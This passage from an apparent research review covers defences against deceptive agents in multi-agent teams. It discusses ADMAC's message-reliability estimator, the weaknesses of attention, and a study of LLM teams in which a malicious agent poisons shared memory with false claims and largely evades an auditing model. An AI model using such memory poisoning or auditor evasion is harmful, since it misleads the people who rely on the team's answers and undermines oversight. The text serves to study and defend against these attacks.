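| All cooperative, median of messages instead of a sum | 50.9 |
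| No communication | 45.9 |
| Naive self-interested agent, no filter | 44.5 |
| Naive self-interested agent, with filter | 64.9 |
| Omniscient self-interested agent, with filter | 56.5 |

One deceptive agent removed the whole benefit of communication when the team had no filter. The filter restored most of that benefit, and preserved some of it even against the omniscient agent. Several of the perception systems used the median as a protection, but it reduced this team's performance far more than the filter did because it discards information that only one agent has.

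The omniscient result in this task may be too favourable. While the attacker trained, the receivers calculated a confidence only for its messages, so it could not learn to cast doubt on honest agents. Mitchell and colleagues note that their training setup made manipulation harder to learn. Training also penalised messages that differed too much from honest ones.

### Learning which messages help

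ADMAC, the system in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, learns to judge messages from labelled examples. It also changes how messages enter a decision. The receiver does not merge them into one vector before its policy acts. Each message produces its own list of preferences, with one number per available action, and the receiver adds up these lists:

$$v_i = b(h_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} r_{ij}\; p(o_i, m_j), \qquad 0 \le r_{ij} \le 1$$

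Here b gives the preferences based on the receiver's own hidden state h, and p gives those based on message m and observation o. A separate network, the reliability estimator, outputs r. A softmax over the total v gives the probability of each action.

Suppose a car's own preferences are 1 for advancing and 0 for braking. An honest message contributes (−1, 2) and a malicious one (3, −1). If both have a reliability of 1, the total is (3, 1) and the car advances with 88% probability. If the estimator gives the malicious message a reliability of 0.1, the total is (0.3, 1.9) and the probability falls to 17%. The paper proves that lowering a message's reliability always lowers the probability of the action that message favours most.

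The researchers train the estimator after the team has learned to communicate without attacks. They replace some messages with random ones and others with messages that gradient descent has made harmful. They define the best action as the one the receiver would most likely choose without interference, and label a message reliable if its preference for that action is above its average preference over all actions. A harmless false message can therefore be labeled reliable, and an honest message that points to a poor action can be labeled unreliable. The training set contains about 300,000 examples.

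The estimator evaluates a message using the receiver's observation and hidden state, and ADMAC updates that hidden state from observations alone. A malicious sender therefore cannot corrupt the evidence used to check its messages, as it could in TarMAC, where messages also change the state that produces the query. But this also means the receiver has no record of which teammates misled it before.

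The tests use three tasks with five agents each. In Food Collector, agents broadcast the coordinates of food that a teammate needs. In Predator Prey, they search a 10 × 10 grid for a stationary prey and can see only one cell around them. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but depends on others to collect it. All message entries lie between −1 and 1, and the four attacks change them as follows:

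- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- The most harmful of ten random messages.
- One gradient step that moves every entry by 1.
- Five gradient steps that move every entry by 0.3 each.

The paper compares ADMAC with TarMAC, which serves as an attention baseline, adversarial training, and AME, in which agents follow the consensus among random subsets of their messages. ADMAC did best overall, measured by the average number of steps each team needed to finish. Adversarial training helped against strong attacks but made the team slightly worse without one. AME performed poorly even without an attack, because a consensus excludes information that only one agent has.

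TarMAC had no defence and was not trained on hostile messages, so its losses do not show that attention is worse than averaging. In a more informative test, the researchers removed ADMAC's estimator, so every message had a reliability of one and the team simply added up the preferences. This version was sometimes slightly more robust than TarMAC, which is weak evidence that attention adds some vulnerability, but the two systems also differ in where messages enter the policy. Most of ADMAC's robustness came from the estimator, and a hypothetical estimator that made no mistakes did better still.

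Each message in these attacks has the same probability of being hostile, so the hostile senders change at every step, unlike a single malicious sender. At a probability of 0.3, a receiver gets an average of 1.2 hostile messages out of four. The estimator was also trained on attacks with the same aim as most of the test attacks, although the test attacks calculated their messages differently. ADMAC also did well against attacks with a different aim, but the paper does not report whether any attack took the estimator into account. This matters because the message filter in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* lost much of its benefit once an attacker retrained against it.

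The paper acknowledges that reliability is hard to judge when a message contains information that no other agent has. In Treasure Hunt, for example, a receiver has little information of its own to check where another agent's treasure is.

Adding a reliability estimator to TarMAC would protect it less than the same estimator protects ADMAC, because softmax makes each message's weight depend on the other messages' scores. Suppose a malicious message scores 5.14 in a team of 20 and the other messages score zero, so it gets 90% of the weight. If the receiver multiplies that weight by a reliability of 0.1 and rescales all the weights to sum to one, the malicious message still gets 47%. The reliability would have to be below 0.006 to reduce it to an equal share. In ADMAC, a reliability of 0.1 cuts a message's contribution to a tenth whatever the other messages are. LUCIA, the trust-based defence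 for vehicles, partly avoids this problem by also multiplying the score by the sender's trust value.

### Attention between language models

Language models in a team exchange text and use attention to read it. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured how much attention an honest agent gave a malicious one. In their teams, three agents answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then decide by majority vote. The team also keeps a shared memory of past discussions that led to correct answers and retrieves similar ones for new questions. The malicious agent tries to get the team to give a particular wrong answer. It can argue for that answer directly, or it can leave a misleading claim in an earlier discussion so that the team later retrieves it from memory.

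Ahn and Chang measured attention on one medical question with one model, Gemma4-31B. They took the weights just before an honest agent stated its revised answer and averaged them over all heads in three layers. When the malicious agent argued directly, each token of its message got 0.35 times as much attention as a token of the other honest agent's message. The ratio rose to 0.76 when the shared memory contained the misleading claim and the malicious agent referred to it. The claim in the memory got 2.60 times as much attention per token as the rest of the retrieved text.

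The low first ratio is consistent with the idea that a trained model can give less attention to a bad teammate. But the ratio is per token, so a malicious message three times as long as the honest one would still have received slightly more attention in total. The malicious agent's wording also differed between the two conditions, so the poisoned memory may not account for the whole increase.

A malicious agent also has less direct control over attention in a language-model team than in TarMAC, where it can send a key of any length and direction. It chooses only words, and the receiving model computes the keys and values from them, with a different set in every layer and head. Those keys also depend on the text that comes earlier in the receiver's input. The sender can still try to find words that capture attention.

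Attention weights don't prove influence. A token can get a large weight while its value changes the output very little, as with attention sinks. Information from the malicious message can also reach the answer through other tokens if earlier layers copied it into them. To test influence, a researcher could block the honest agent's attention to the malicious message and see whether the agent's answer changes.

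Ahn and Chang measured the attack's success separately, on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table shows how often the team switched to the attacker's answer, as a percentage of the medical questions it had answered correctly without an attack.

| Attack | gpt-5.4-nano | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious agent argues directly | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| Claim in memory, malicious agent absent | 49.3 | 64.6 |
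| Claim in memory, malicious agent refers to it | 79.1 | 89.9 |

The middle row shows why attention to the malicious agent is a poor measure of its influence. That agent was absent from the final discussion, so no other agent could attend to its message, yet the attack succeeded about half the time or more. In the one case with measured weights, the malicious message always received less attention per token than the honest one.

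An attacker can also exploit a signal of reliability used to filter the team's memory. In the simpler of the two memory systems, the team stores a discussion only if its final answer was correct. This checks the answer but not every statement leading to it, so the malicious agent can help solve the earlier question and still leave a false claim in the record. On the medical benchmark, the team stored at least one such record in 98.5% of cases with gpt-5.4-nano.

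An attacker cannot change what an honest agent already knows, so that knowledge should provide a check on the attack, but the agents did not always use it. On questions that require step-by-step reasoning, the full attack succeeded in 32.5% of cases with gpt-5.4-nano and 87.8% with Gemma4-31B. Ahn and Chang attribute the lower rate to agents working out the answer again for themselves. In one gpt-5.4-nano discussion, however, an honest agent calculated the correct price and then chose the wrong one because the retrieved record seemed to apply.

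Ahn and Chang also had another model review the discussions for suspicious behaviour. Counting every flagged attack as a failure lowers the attack's success rate on the medical questions only from 79.1% to 67.2%, even though the attacker used a fixed template and did not adapt to the auditor. The auditor flagged the earlier discussions, where the attacker had planted its claims, in just 3.0% of the medical cases, because recognising a false medical claim requires specialist knowledge that the transcript does not supply.
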